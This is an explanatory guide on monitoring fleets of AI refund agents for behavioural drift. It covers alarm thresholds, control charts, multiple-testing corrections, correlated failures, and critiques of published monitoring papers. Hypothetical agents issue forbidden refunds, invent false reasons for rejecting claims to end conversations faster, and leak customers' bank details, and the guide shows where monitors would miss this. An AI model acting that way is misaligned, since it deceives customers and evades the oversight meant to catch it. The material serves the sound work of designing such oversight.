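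Whether 15% is enough depends on the response. Suppose a review takes two days, during which the agent keeps working. If the company stops the agent at once, it prevents further forbidden refunds, but staff must handle the agent's 100 conversations at $6 each. If the company does nothing, a drifted agent pays out $6,000 in forbidden refunds before someone discovers the problem in some other way.

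| Response | Cost if the agent is sound | Cost if it has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 |
| Review within two days | $50 | $1,000 |
| Stop at once, then review | $650 | $650 |

For the 118 agents that triggered an alarm, doing nothing would cost $108,000, stopping them all about $77,000, and reviewing them all $23,000.

The cost rule can mislead here if the company compares stopping an agent only with doing nothing. Stopping costs $650 if the agent is sound and saves $5,350 if it has drifted, so stopping seems justified at a 15% probability of drift, which is above the 11% threshold. But the company could also review the agent. Compared with a review, stopping costs $600 more if the agent is sound and saves only $350 more if it has drifted, so the probability of drift must be above 600 / 950, or 63%, to justify stopping. The company should compare each response with the next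 milder one and set a separate threshold for each.

If labelled cases show how the 118 alarms are spread over the scores, one score can support both decisions:

| Score | Agents | Drifted | Probability of drift | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | 10 | 8 | 80% | Stop at once, then review |
| 65 to 80 | 108 | 10 | 9% | Review |
| Above 80 | 9,882 | 2 | 0.02% | None |

These probabilities are averages too. If agents that score between 80 and 82 had a 2% chance of having drifted, the company should raise its review threshold to 82. For the lowest scores, where 8 of 10 agents had drifted, the true share could be from about 44% to 97%, so the company should pool several weeks of cases before it lets a program stop agents on this basis.

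### Measuring normal variation

A company that has just launched its agents has no labelled cases of drift, but it can measure how much the scores of sound agents vary by chance and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores cross it. This sets the false-alarm rate but doesn't give the probability that an agent has drifted. The false-alarm rate of a fixed cut-off, such as the Agent Stability Index's 0.75, is unknown in a given fleet until someone measures it there.

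*Recursive Governance* sets its threshold from chance variation. A program converts the agent's written reasoning in each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It averages the embeddings of a set of approved runs and, separately, those of the agent's latest 100 runs. The drift measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction.

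Even a sound agent rarely has a drift measure of exactly 0, because both averages come from limited samples. To find out how large the measure becomes by chance, the program uses a matched bootstrap. For the agents with the most potential for harm, it has 500 approved runs. It draws 500 at random from these, allowing repeats, and averages them. It then draws another 100, averages those, and records the drift measure between the two averages. After 1,000 repetitions, it sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

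A more obvious method is to split the 500 approved runs into halves and compare those. This produces the wrong threshold because the samples have the wrong sizes. The measure's typical size for a sound agent is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two averages:

- Two halves of 250 runs: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- 500 approved runs against 100 recent ones: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

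A sound agent's drift measure is thus typically 50% larger than the half-split comparison suggests. With the simulation's 128-number embeddings, the measure varies by only about an eighth around its average, so a 50% shift puts nearly every sound agent over the threshold. The paper reports that about 90% of them exceeded a threshold meant to flag only 5%.

For the least risky agents, which have only 50 approved runs, the same half-split method errs in the other direction and sets the threshold too high. Comparing two halves of 25 runs gives 0.08, while the real comparison of 50 runs with 100 gives 0.03. The method set the threshold at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so one drifted agent raised only a mild alarm.

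The matched bootstrap produced the clean separation, mentioned earlier, of ten validated agents from seven drifted ones. But the test used synthetic embeddings rather than ones from a language model, and its designers created the drift by moving the vectors a distance that the paper calls substantial. The result is good evidence that the method controls false alarms when its assumptions hold, but little evidence that the method would catch the refund habit. If the habit affected 3 of an agent's latest 100 runs, the average would move only 3% as far as if it affected all of them.

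The bootstrap also assumes that recent runs are random draws from the same mix as the approved ones. The paper notes that this may not be true of real work, in which case the threshold would be too tight. For example, a wave of kettle claims changes many of an agent's runs in the same week. The refund company can allow for this by using the scores of whole past weeks instead of reshuffling individual runs. But 10,000 agents over 12 weeks provide only 12 examples of how a week can be unusual, and if some of those agents had already drifted, their low scores would make the threshold too lenient.

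RiskGate, the monitoring system in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, starts from a similar simulation. It draws 5,000 artificial windows of 300 transactions from the reference mix of outcomes and measures how far each differs from that mix. It does the same with windows of 200 tool calls. Either measure can raise an alarm, so each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the combined rate at or below 1%. That limit applies to a single check, and repeated checks add more false alarms. The simulation also treats events as independent, so it too would underestimate the effect of a week of kettle claims.

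### Separate lines for review and quarantine

As the cost rule suggests, *Recursive Governance* uses two thresholds because a review costs less than taking an agent offline. An agent whose drift measure is between 1 and 1.5 times the lower threshold keeps working while a person reads a sample of its reasoning. Above 1.5 times, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on its output. In the simulation, one failed agent caused the system to block six others. The cost of a false alarm at the upper threshold therefore has to include the work that the dependent agents would have done.

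The paper uses the same multiplier, 1.5, for all agents and does not derive it from costs or give its false-alarm rate. A company could set a quarantine threshold from the same bootstrap, for example at the value that one result in 1,000 exceeds. It would need far more than 1,000 repetitions, or the threshold would depend on one or two extreme results.

The second threshold also offers less protection than it seems to, because the system quarantines an agent if nobody resolves its mild alarm within 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the agent's risk tier. With 10,000 agents in the highest tier and a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers would have two days to clear 500 false alarms per monitoring window. The system would quarantine any agent whose false alarm they didn't clear in time.

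The tiers' false-alarm rates don't follow an obvious cost rule either. The rate is 5% for the tier with the most potential for harm, which includes an agent that executes trades, 1% for the middle tier, and 10% for the lowest, which includes an agent that feeds a status dashboard. A miss should do the least harm in the lowest tier, so that tier should have the lowest false-alarm rate unless reviews of its agents are very cheap. The refund company should work out the rule separately for agents that can refund $20 and agents that can refund $2,000.

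### A threshold that rises when people dismiss alerts

*Moral Anchor System* (Ravindran, 2025) proposes software that becomes less quick to raise alerts when reviewers keep finding nothing wrong. The software estimates how useful, empathetic and rule-abiding an agent currently is, and raises an alert when its uncertainty about these values exceeds 0.45. If a person dismisses three alerts in a row, this threshold rises by 0.1. A person can also change the threshold by hand, but the paper describes no automatic rule for lowering it.

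The refund company could not safely use this rule. When 15% of alarms are right, there is a 61% chance that the first three are all false. If the share stayed at 15%, the threshold would rise after about every four alarms on average, even though each review is still worth its cost. A tired reviewer who dismisses three alerts without reading them would also raise the threshold.

Three dismissals are also very weak evidence that the threshold is too sensitive. With a limit of 1%, the company would need about 300 dismissals in a row, all after proper reviews of agents close to the threshold, to be 95% confident that reviewing such agents is not worthwhile.

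Ravindran tested the system in a five-by-five maze, where agents learned by trial and error to reach a goal. Ravindran created drift by adding noise to what the agents had learned. The abstract reports a detection accuracy of 85% and a false-positive rate "improving to 0.08 after adaptation". But in the results table, which averages three runs per setting, the system detected 64% to 73% of drifted steps and raised false alarms on 55% to 59% of sound ones.

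The figure of 0.08 might describe the end of a run, after the threshold had risen, but the results section reports no such measurement. The 85% doesn't fit the table either. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of drifted steps that the system flags and the share of sound steps that it leaves alone, so at these rates it could not exceed 73% for any mix of steps. The paper also reports a "drift reduction" of up to 73%, but this figure is the detection rate, which does not show that the system prevented any drift.

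This discrepancy would change the refund company's decision. The maze results are rates per step, but suppose the company's alarm had the same rates for agents. If 20 of 10,000 agents had drifted, a detection rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 56% would mean about 15 correct alarms and 5,600 false ones. An alarm would raise the probability that an agent had drifted from 0.2% to only 0.26%, which is too low to justify even a review. If the 85% in the abstract is the detection rate, the abstract's figures would raise the probability to 2.1%, and a review would be worthwhile.

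The table also suggests that the starting threshold made little difference. Doubling a separate anomaly threshold from 10 to 20 changed both rates by no more than about two percentage points.

### A threshold on the wrong scale

To decide when to suspend a drifting judge model, *Qualixar OS* measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the judge's scores and the reference, with a threshold of 0.877. This divergence compares each of the two distributions with their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have nothing in common. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms (bits) but only 0.693 with natural logarithms, so a divergence computed with natural logarithms could never reach the threshold.

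The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm in its formula. If the software uses natural logarithms, no judge can cross the threshold. It might, because the platform is written in TypeScript, whose basic logarithm function is the natural one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a later paper on the framework from which the platform takes its formulas, gives the divergence a range from 0 to 1, which suggests base 2. An operator should check which base the code uses.

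A threshold of 0.877 is extremely high, even in bits. A judge whose approval rate falls from 95% to 5% has a divergence of only 0.71. The rate would have to fall from 98.3% to 1.7% before the platform suspended the judge. The Mistral judge that gave 93% of research proposals the same score would also pass, with a divergence of about 0.44 if its predecessor had spread its scores evenly over five values.

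The threshold of 0.877 in *Qualixar OS* may come from a different kind of measurement. *Qualixar OS* calls the threshold Θ and cites *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) as its source. In that paper, Θ is a reliability index from 0 to 1, where higher is better, that combines compliance with rules, absence of drift, recovery from violations and resilience under stress. Bhardwaj reports values above 0.90 for all seven models tested. A value of 0.877 would be unremarkable on that index, but as a limit on divergence, where higher is worse, it permits almost any change. Bhardwaj also wrote *Qualixar OS*, so this may be a reuse of the symbol rather than a misreading of someone else's work. The evidence cited for the threshold also needs checking, because *Qualixar OS* refers to a calibration on 18,000 sessions, while the abstract of the earlier paper reports 1,980.

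Bhardwaj does provide a formula that could help to set a more sensible limit. It models drift as a quantity that fluctuates around an average of α/γ, where α is the agent's tendency to drift and γ is the strength with which enforcement pulls it back. Random noise has a size of σ. The probability that drift is more than η above its average at a given moment is then at most:

exp(−γη² / σ²)

In this model, the standard deviation of the fluctuations is σ/√(2γ), so a company can estimate everything it needs from ordinary records. If drift averages 0.10 in normal work with a standard deviation of 0.03, a threshold of about 0.19 keeps the false alarm rate at a single check to roughly 1% or less. This assumes, as the model does, that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, so the company should compare the result with its own records of sound agents.

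### Rewards that decide the threshold

RiskGate uses a learning algorithm to adjust its simulated threshold. Out of seven or eight candidate thresholds, the algorithm favors those that have produced the most reward so far, but occasionally tries the others. It gives less weight to older results so that it can adapt. Because it selects for reward, the threshold it settles on may not have the false-alarm rate that the simulation was meant to guarantee.

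The rewards are as follows:

| | Anomaly | No anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| System blocks the action | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| System allows the action | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The penalty for a false alarm is twice the penalty for a missed anomaly, which at face value favours missing drift. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* describes these penalties in two incompatible ways. In one passage, it describes them as a conservative preference for accepting some false positives over safety violations. In another, it attributes the heavier penalty for false positives to "operational asymmetry".

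The two errors are equally bad once the rewards for correct decisions are counted, so neither description fits. Blocking a harmless action earns −2.0 instead of +0.5, a loss of 2.5. Allowing an anomaly earns −1.0 instead of +1.5, also a loss of 2.5. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, so the system should block an action only if it is more likely than not to be an anomaly. The algorithm uses rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't change the result.

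Equal costs are a poor fit for a company that loses 100 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. They also cause problems when anomalies are rare. Suppose that 0.2% of actions are anomalies, and that a threshold catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its average reward is 0.477 per action. A threshold so high that the system never blocks anything averages 0.497, so the algorithm would learn to choose it. With these detection and false-alarm rates, the first threshold has the higher average reward only if anomalies make up at least about 1.1% of actions. The paper has no empirical evaluation, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice. Some of RiskGate's other checks, such as the rule against several small transfers to one account, don't depend on these rewards.

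RiskGate also falls back to conservative fixed thresholds if the algorithm's rewards or its choice of threshold become erratic. It measures how unusual each of the two is in standard deviations, multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and falls back when the total exceeds 3.0. The paper interprets this as roughly three standard deviations, which is right only if the two always move together. If they vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.72, so 3.0 is more than four standard deviations from normal. Under a bell curve, chance alone would then trigger the fallback about once in 60,000 checks instead of once in 740, and the fallback would also react later to real instability.

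The refund company could use the same kind of algorithm if it derived the rewards from its own costs. To make a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, it could change the reward for a missed anomaly from −1.0 to −248.5 and keep the other three rewards. The threshold that catches 90% of anomalies would then earn a higher reward than the threshold that never blocks anything, even at a base rate of 0.2%.

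## Watching many agents over time

The refund company chose a threshold that flags 1% of sound agents each time it scores the fleet. If it starts scoring every agent daily, a sound agent has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and a 97% chance within a year, assuming its scores vary independently from day to day.

Two waiting times measure how well a repeated check performs. The average run length is the expected number of checks until a false alarm. The detection delay is the expected number of checks between a real change and the alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, the average run length is 100 checks, but about half of the sound agents will have triggered a false alarm by the 69th check.

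### Two control charts

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first change-detection methods to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a measurement fell outside fixed limits. In 1954 Page proposed adding up past deviations, which detects small changes faster.

Suppose a sound agent's daily score averages 86, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A fixed-limit chart usually sets its limits three standard deviations from the average, here at 80 and 92. The chart uses only the latest score, so an agent could score 83 every day for a month without triggering an alarm.

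The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) keeps a running total of how far the scores fall short of the baseline:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (baseline − score_t) − k)

The total, S, starts at zero and never goes below it, so a good month can't hide a later decline. The allowance k makes S shrink when scores are close to the baseline. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Here k is 1 point (half a standard deviation) and h is 10 points (five standard deviations). In the following series, the agent's true average falls from 86 to 84 after day 4.

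| Day | Score | 86 − score − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 84 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 88 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 82 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 86 | −1 | 4 |
| 9 | 84 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 82 | 3 | 8 |
| 11 | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 84 | 1 | 9 |
| 13 | 83 | 2 | 11, alarm |

The alarm comes on the ninth check after the drop. The fixed-limit chart raises none, because the lowest score is 82.

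The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. S was last at zero on day 4, so the company should look for a tool update or a new memory from around then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, estimates the new average by first dividing S by the number of checks since S was last zero. For a drop, the company subtracts k and the result from the baseline, which here gives 86 − 1 − 11/9, or 83.8.

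The usual k is half of δ, the drop that the company most wants to detect. If scores follow a bell curve, the evidence from one score that the average has fallen by δ is proportional to (baseline − score) − δ/2, so with k = δ/2, S is a running total of evidence for the drop. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this chart detects a shift of δ sooner than any other chart with the same average run length. The proof, which Halme and Koivunen attribute to Moustakides, is for the worst-case delay and assumes independent scores and a known distribution before and after the change, which the refund company won't have.

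### How long each chart takes

The textbook chapter gives average waiting times for both charts, counted in checks. The last column is for a CUSUM that starts at h/2 instead of zero.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limits | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
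| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The fixed-limit figures follow from the bell curve. A sound score falls outside the limits 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 checks. The CUSUM figures need numerical methods. A tutorial from the statistics software company SigmaXL gives the same 10.38 checks for a shift of one standard deviation.

The CUSUM detects a small, lasting drop about four times as fast as fixed limits do, and it raises fewer false alarms. Fixed limits detect a sudden, large drop slightly faster, so many operators run both charts and accept the false alarms from both.

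The CUSUM figures are for a two-sided chart, which keeps one total for drops and another for rises. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) shows how the two-sided run length follows from the run lengths of the two one-sided charts. The worked example tracks only drops, so it would go about 930 checks between false alarms. The company should probably track rises too, because a judge model that has become more lenient would raise the scores.

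The head start is useful after a correction, such as clearing an agent's memory. The company can restart the agent's total at 5 points instead of 0. If the correction failed and the score is still one standard deviation low, the chart then raises an alarm after about six checks instead of ten. If the correction worked, the average run length before a false alarm falls by only 7.5%.

### When one day's score depends on the last

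These figures assume that agents' scores are independent, but they often aren't. A wave of kettle claims lasts for days, and an agent's memory carries over from one conversation to the next. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that even within a single record, each step depends on what came before. They consider estimating reliable failure rates from such records an open problem.

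Suppose each day's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 0.25 with the day before that, and so on. In the worked example, ten scores trigger an alarm if together they fall more than 20 points short of the baseline. For a sound agent with independent scores, the chance of this in any ten days is about 0.08%. With the correlation, it is about 2.5%, roughly 30 times as high, because low days tend to come together. The real average run length would therefore be far below 465.

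Correlation can also make the fixed limits too narrow. Many control charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive scores. A correlation of 0.5 makes those differences smaller, so the estimate would be 1.4 points instead of 2. The limits would move to about 82 and 90, and the chart would flag one sound score in 29 instead of one in 370.

Scores from overlapping samples are correlated even if the conversations are independent. If the Agent Stability Index's window moves forward one interaction at a time, neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 interactions, so the second and third low scores needed for an alarm add almost no evidence.

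The company can avoid overlap by scoring each conversation only once. To account for the correlation that remains, it should run the chart on several months of past scores from agents that reviewers found to be sound, starting with a textbook value for h and raising it until false alarms are rare enough.

### Ten thousand charts

Even if the scores were independent, one false alarm per 465 checks would be a lot for a large fleet. If the company scored 10,000 agents daily, it would get about 21 false alarms a day and, at $50 per review, spend roughly $1,000 a day on unnecessary reviews. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common misalignment is among the agents.

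Raising h makes false alarms rarer and increases the delay only modestly. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the delay that grows only with the logarithm of the run length. For a drop of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 checks to the CUSUM's delay. Making them a thousand times rarer would increase the delay from about 10 checks to 24. If the company widened the limits of the fixed-limit chart to achieve the same thousandfold reduction, the chart's delay would rise from 44 checks to about 9,000.

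Raising h from 10 to 16 points would leave the refund company with about one false alarm a day instead of 21, but the average delay would increase from 10 days to 16. If a drifted agent costs $500 a day in forbidden refunds, the six extra days cost $3,000 per agent. The company would save about $1,000 a day on reviews, so the higher limit saves money overall only if fewer than one agent begins to drift every three days.

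A company can also adjust directly for the number of agents with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% when it scores 10,000 agents once, the company would flag an agent only if an aligned agent had less than a 0.0005% chance of scoring that low.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents that are sound, to at most 10% in this example. For each of its 10,000 agents, the company calculates a p-value, the probability that a sound agent would score at least this low by chance. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th value is no more than r × 10% / 10,000. It then flags the agents with the first r p-values.

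The following table applies each rule to a single look at 10,000 agents, of which 20 have drifted, with their scores falling by four standard deviations (8 points). As before, each unnecessary review costs $50 and each missed agent costs $5,000.

| Rule | Drifted agents found | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate per agent | 19 | 100 | about $10,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 13 | 1 or 2 | about $35,000 |
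| Bonferroni at 5% | 7 | almost none | about $65,000 |

With these costs, the company should not correct for the number of agents when it decides which ones to review. Unnecessary reviews are cheap, and the stricter rules avoid a hundred of them but miss 7 and 13 drifted agents. Such a correction makes more sense when the response is expensive, such as stopping an agent at once.

Even then, the false discovery rate is only an average over the flagged agents. An agent that barely meets the 10% rule has about a 57% chance of having drifted, which is below the 63% the company needs to justify stopping it.

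If monitoring continues, a strict rule that misses an agent today can still flag it later, so the strictness delays detection. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, measured this delay in a simulation with 100 streams of data. After 100 checks, the averages of 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation. Their charts resemble the CUSUM but add up the evidence for every possible start of the shift instead of keeping only the strongest.

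| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 checks, if nothing changes | Checks to find 80% of 10 changed streams | Checks to find 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg type | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni type | 3% | 104 | 112 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule detects changes faster when more streams change, because each detection lowers the evidence it requires for the next. The Bonferroni rule requires the same evidence however many streams have changed. Both rules would be slower with 10,000 streams.

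### Guarantees that hold at every moment

A company usually looks closely at its fleet when an alarm goes off, but a guarantee for a date chosen in advance doesn't cover that moment. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an existing method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% on any fixed date. When no stream had changed, the method still made at least one false report within 400 checks in 91% of runs.

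They also prove that any alarm with a finite average run length has this problem. Even if nothing ever changes, such an alarm eventually goes off, and everything it reports at that moment is wrong. Controlling the false discovery rate at every possible moment therefore requires an alarm that may never go off if no agent changes. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that achieve this by raising their thresholds over time, which makes them slow to detect late changes.

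As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. If the company plans at most 400 checks and accepts a false discovery rate of 5%, it sets the limit at 0.05/400 per check. It can then stop at any of those checks and act on the results. The rules in the table above use this limit.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) offers another guarantee of this kind. The paper uses "alignment" to mean agreement between a predictive model and its environment, so its alignment score measures how well the model predicts what happens next, not whether an AI agent follows its operator's intentions.

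Before each step, the predictive model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes the real state and scores the prediction. One scoring rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors. If a model gave a refund a 10% chance and a refusal 90%, the score would be 0.02 after a refusal and 1.62 after a refund. The monitor averages these scores and calculates an interval around the average. There is, for example, at least a 95% chance that the intervals contain the true expected average at every step, however often someone looks.

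Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on Markov chains, simple models of systems that move randomly between states. They corrupted copies of these chains and had the monitor compare each copy with a reference model. When the corruption was severe, the monitor identified the worse model after about 30 to 80 observations on average. With milder corruption, it could not distinguish the copy from the correct model within 1,000 steps on three of the eight chains.

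The refund company could use the same formula for any score with a known range, such as whether each conversation breaks the policy. If an agent has broken the policy in 5% of 1,000 conversations, the formula gives an interval of about 5% plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. An ordinary 95% interval, valid for one planned look, would be plus or minus 1.4 points. The wider interval remains valid even if the company checks it after every conversation and the scores aren't independent.

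However, the interval describes the average since monitoring began. If an agent breaks the policy in 1% of its first 3,000 conversations and 10% of the next 300, its overall average rises only to 1.8%. The interval is better for judging an agent's record so far, and the CUSUM is better for detecting a recent change.

### What an average hides

Averaging across agents can hide a serious failure too. Suppose 1,000 agents each score 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then five fall to 0. The average falls only to about 0.945.

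Commercial monitoring tools commonly use averages. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* shows how to set an alert for when an agent's mean evaluation score is too low. One example uses a threshold of 0.8 for the task-success score and a duration of 30 minutes, and another uses 0.7 and an hour. Google Cloud offers these alerts to detect "quality drift", an observable decline in an agent's performance.

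If one monitor averages the scores of all 1,000 agents, 158 of those scores would have to fall from 0.95 to 0 before the average went below 0.8, and 264 before it went below the 0.7 threshold. An alert on the average can reveal a broken payment system or a bad model update, but it won't detect five agents with corrupted memories. Google Cloud's example policies calculate the mean separately for each data series, so a company can reduce the problem by giving each agent or small group its own monitor.

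The company could also chart the number of agents below their own limits, which would rise by five in this example. A low percentile is less reliable. The first percentile of 1,000 agents is roughly the tenth-lowest score, which would barely move if only five agents failed.

But averaging scores across agents can reveal a small decline that many of them share. If every agent in the refund company's fleet lost half a point, or a quarter of a standard deviation, each agent's own CUSUM would take about 140 days to raise an alarm. If the agents varied independently, the average of all 10,000 would have a standard deviation of only 0.02 points, so the decline would be obvious the next day.

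The agents' scores don't vary independently, because the same kettle claims and the same judge affect all of them. Even a correlation of 0.05 between any two agents' scores raises the standard deviation of the fleet average from 0.02 to about 0.45 points. The half-point decline would be only slightly larger than an ordinary day's variation. The company should therefore estimate the normal variation of the fleet average from its past values rather than calculate it from the number of agents.

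### Copies that fail together

The refund company's agents all use the same model, so a fault in the model can affect them all on the same day. Suppose that on average 20 agents begin to drift each week. If they drift independently, there will almost never be more than 35 in one week. But the same average could come from a shared fault that has a 0.2% chance each week of affecting all 10,000 agents. At $6,000 per undetected agent, an average week of independent drift would cost $120,000, and the shared fault would cost $60 million.

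Bensalem and colleagues raise the same concern about safety checks. If one model underlies several layers of protection, a single fault can make them all fail at once. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data. Agents in a fleet can also fail together because they influence one another, and that kind of failure needs different checks.

A shared cause can also trigger many false alarms at once. If the judge model starts scoring more harshly, thousands of charts may raise an alarm in the same week. If scores were independent and false alarms averaged 21 a day, there would almost never be more than 40 in a day. A day with 400 alarms therefore probably has a single cause, and the company should test the judge before correcting the agents.

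No single chart handles all these cases, so the company needs charts at three levels:

| Level | What to chart | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | A CUSUM and fixed limits for its own score | A corrupted memory in one agent | A slight decline shared by many agents |
| Groups with the same tool, model version or product | The group's average minus the average of the other agents | A faulty tool or a bad update in part of the fleet | One bad agent, or a change that affects every group |
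| The whole fleet | The average score and the number of alarms per day | A supplier's update to the model, or a changed judge | A few agents that fail completely |

Subtracting the other agents' average score from an agent's score removes most of the variation they share. Suppose that 400 agents receive a new payment tool and their scores each drop by one point. A CUSUM on one agent's scores would take about 38 days to detect the drop. But if a wave of claims affected these agents and the rest of the fleet equally, the difference between the two groups' average scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points, so the drop would be clear within a day.

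A group chart doesn't show which agents have changed. In another of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, methods that pooled all the streams usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that had to identify the changed ones, especially when many had changed. When Halme and Koivunen compared six pooled methods on 100 streams, some were fastest when a single stream had changed, while another improved as the change spread to more streams. After a group or fleet alarm, the company should compare the individual charts to see whether a few agents or all of them have declined.

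The three levels need different limits. With an average run length of 465 days, one fleet chart raises a false alarm about every 15 months, and 50 group charts together raise about one every nine days. The 10,000 individual charts produce nearly all the false alarms, so any increase in the limit h should start with them.

If scoring every agent daily costs too much, the company can monitor them in turn. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that watches one stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or triggers an alarm, then moves to the next. The refund company could use its expensive judge model to monitor several hundred agents this way. A variant for larger fleets always checks the streams with the highest CUSUMs, but adds a small amount each day to the CUSUM of every stream it isn't watching, so that none goes unchecked for long.

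## Finding what the score does not measure

The refund company's charts show only what the company measures. Suppose some agents start inventing reasons when they reject a claim, because a made-up reason ends the conversation sooner than a careful explanation. The rejections are correct, so the company finds no forbidden refunds and no valid claims refused. Customers believe what the agents tell them, so courtesy ratings do not fall. Speed is the only measure that changes, and it improves. Honesty is a missed dimension because it matters to the company but is not part of the score.

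### What happens to the qualities a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the pursuit of an incomplete objective must end in harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world to raise an objective that names only some of these attributes. The result needs four assumptions:

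- The attributes share a limited resource, such as time. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually costs the person more than it brings.
- The robot keeps pushing until the objective is as high as it can go.
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall low enough to do serious damage.

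Under these assumptions, the person ends up worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the robot pursues it. The size of the loss depends only on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

For example, suppose a company values an agent's speed and honesty equally, so the total value is the sum of the two, but the score counts only speed. The agent's effort is limited, so at a given speed its honesty can be at most 10 − speed²/10.

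| Speed (the score) | Honesty | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

The company gains at first because the agent was too slow. Above a speed of 5, each extra point of speed lowers honesty by more than a point, and at 8 the company has lost its whole gain, although the score has quadrupled. The total never falls below 10 if the worst the agent can do is give no explanation (zero honesty), but it can fall below zero if the agent can save more time by misleading customers about their legal rights.

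The theorem does not apply to a score that the company only watches, because nothing pushes that score upwards. Honesty may still decline for other reasons without the score showing it, but the score would not be the cause. Once the company uses the score to decide which memories to delete or which prompt to keep, it is optimising the score, even if no agent tries to game it. How far it pushes the score depends on its rule for intervening. If it corrects only agents that score below 80, it stops pushing once they reach 80, whereas replacing the lowest-scoring tenth of the fleet every week keeps pushing scores up indefinitely.

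Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the agent hold constant every attribute that the objective leaves out. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody can list those attributes. The second is to keep changing the objective so that it rewards whichever attribute currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, raising speed from 2 lowers honesty by only about 0.4 points for each point of speed gained, so the company is right to score speed. Once speed is above 5, it should score honesty instead. This second remedy works only if the agent sacrifices honesty solely to gain speed, and if the company revises the score faster than the agent's behaviour changes.

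A score can also do damage by rewarding something that matters only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, followed by a long period with little or none. If the agent also gets a twentieth of the large reward for every step it spends at an intermediate stage, its best strategy is to stay there and never reach the goal. Similarly, a small credit for each clarifying question could favour refund agents that never decide a claim.

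### Where the gaps come from

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 sets of agent-safety tests and sorts the risks into ten categories. Several of the categories cover harm that a score built from single conversations would miss.

Some harm builds up over many steps that look acceptable individually, like the five transfers just below the approval limit in the Viability Index's fraud example. Long tasks can also weaken an agent's instructions, even without an attacker. When the agent's context fills up, the software may summarise the earlier part, and Li, Fung and colleagues warn that the summary can drop a rule such as "confirm before acting". A company that scores mostly short conversations will rarely sample one long enough for this to happen.

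Other acts are severe but so rare that a random sample is unlikely to catch them. Suppose an agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger in one of every 50,000 conversations. The fleet's 3.5 million weekly conversations would then include 70 leaks. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 2% chance of containing one, and the company would have to read about 150,000 for a 95% chance. A program that searches every outgoing message for account numbers is a better safeguard than any average score.

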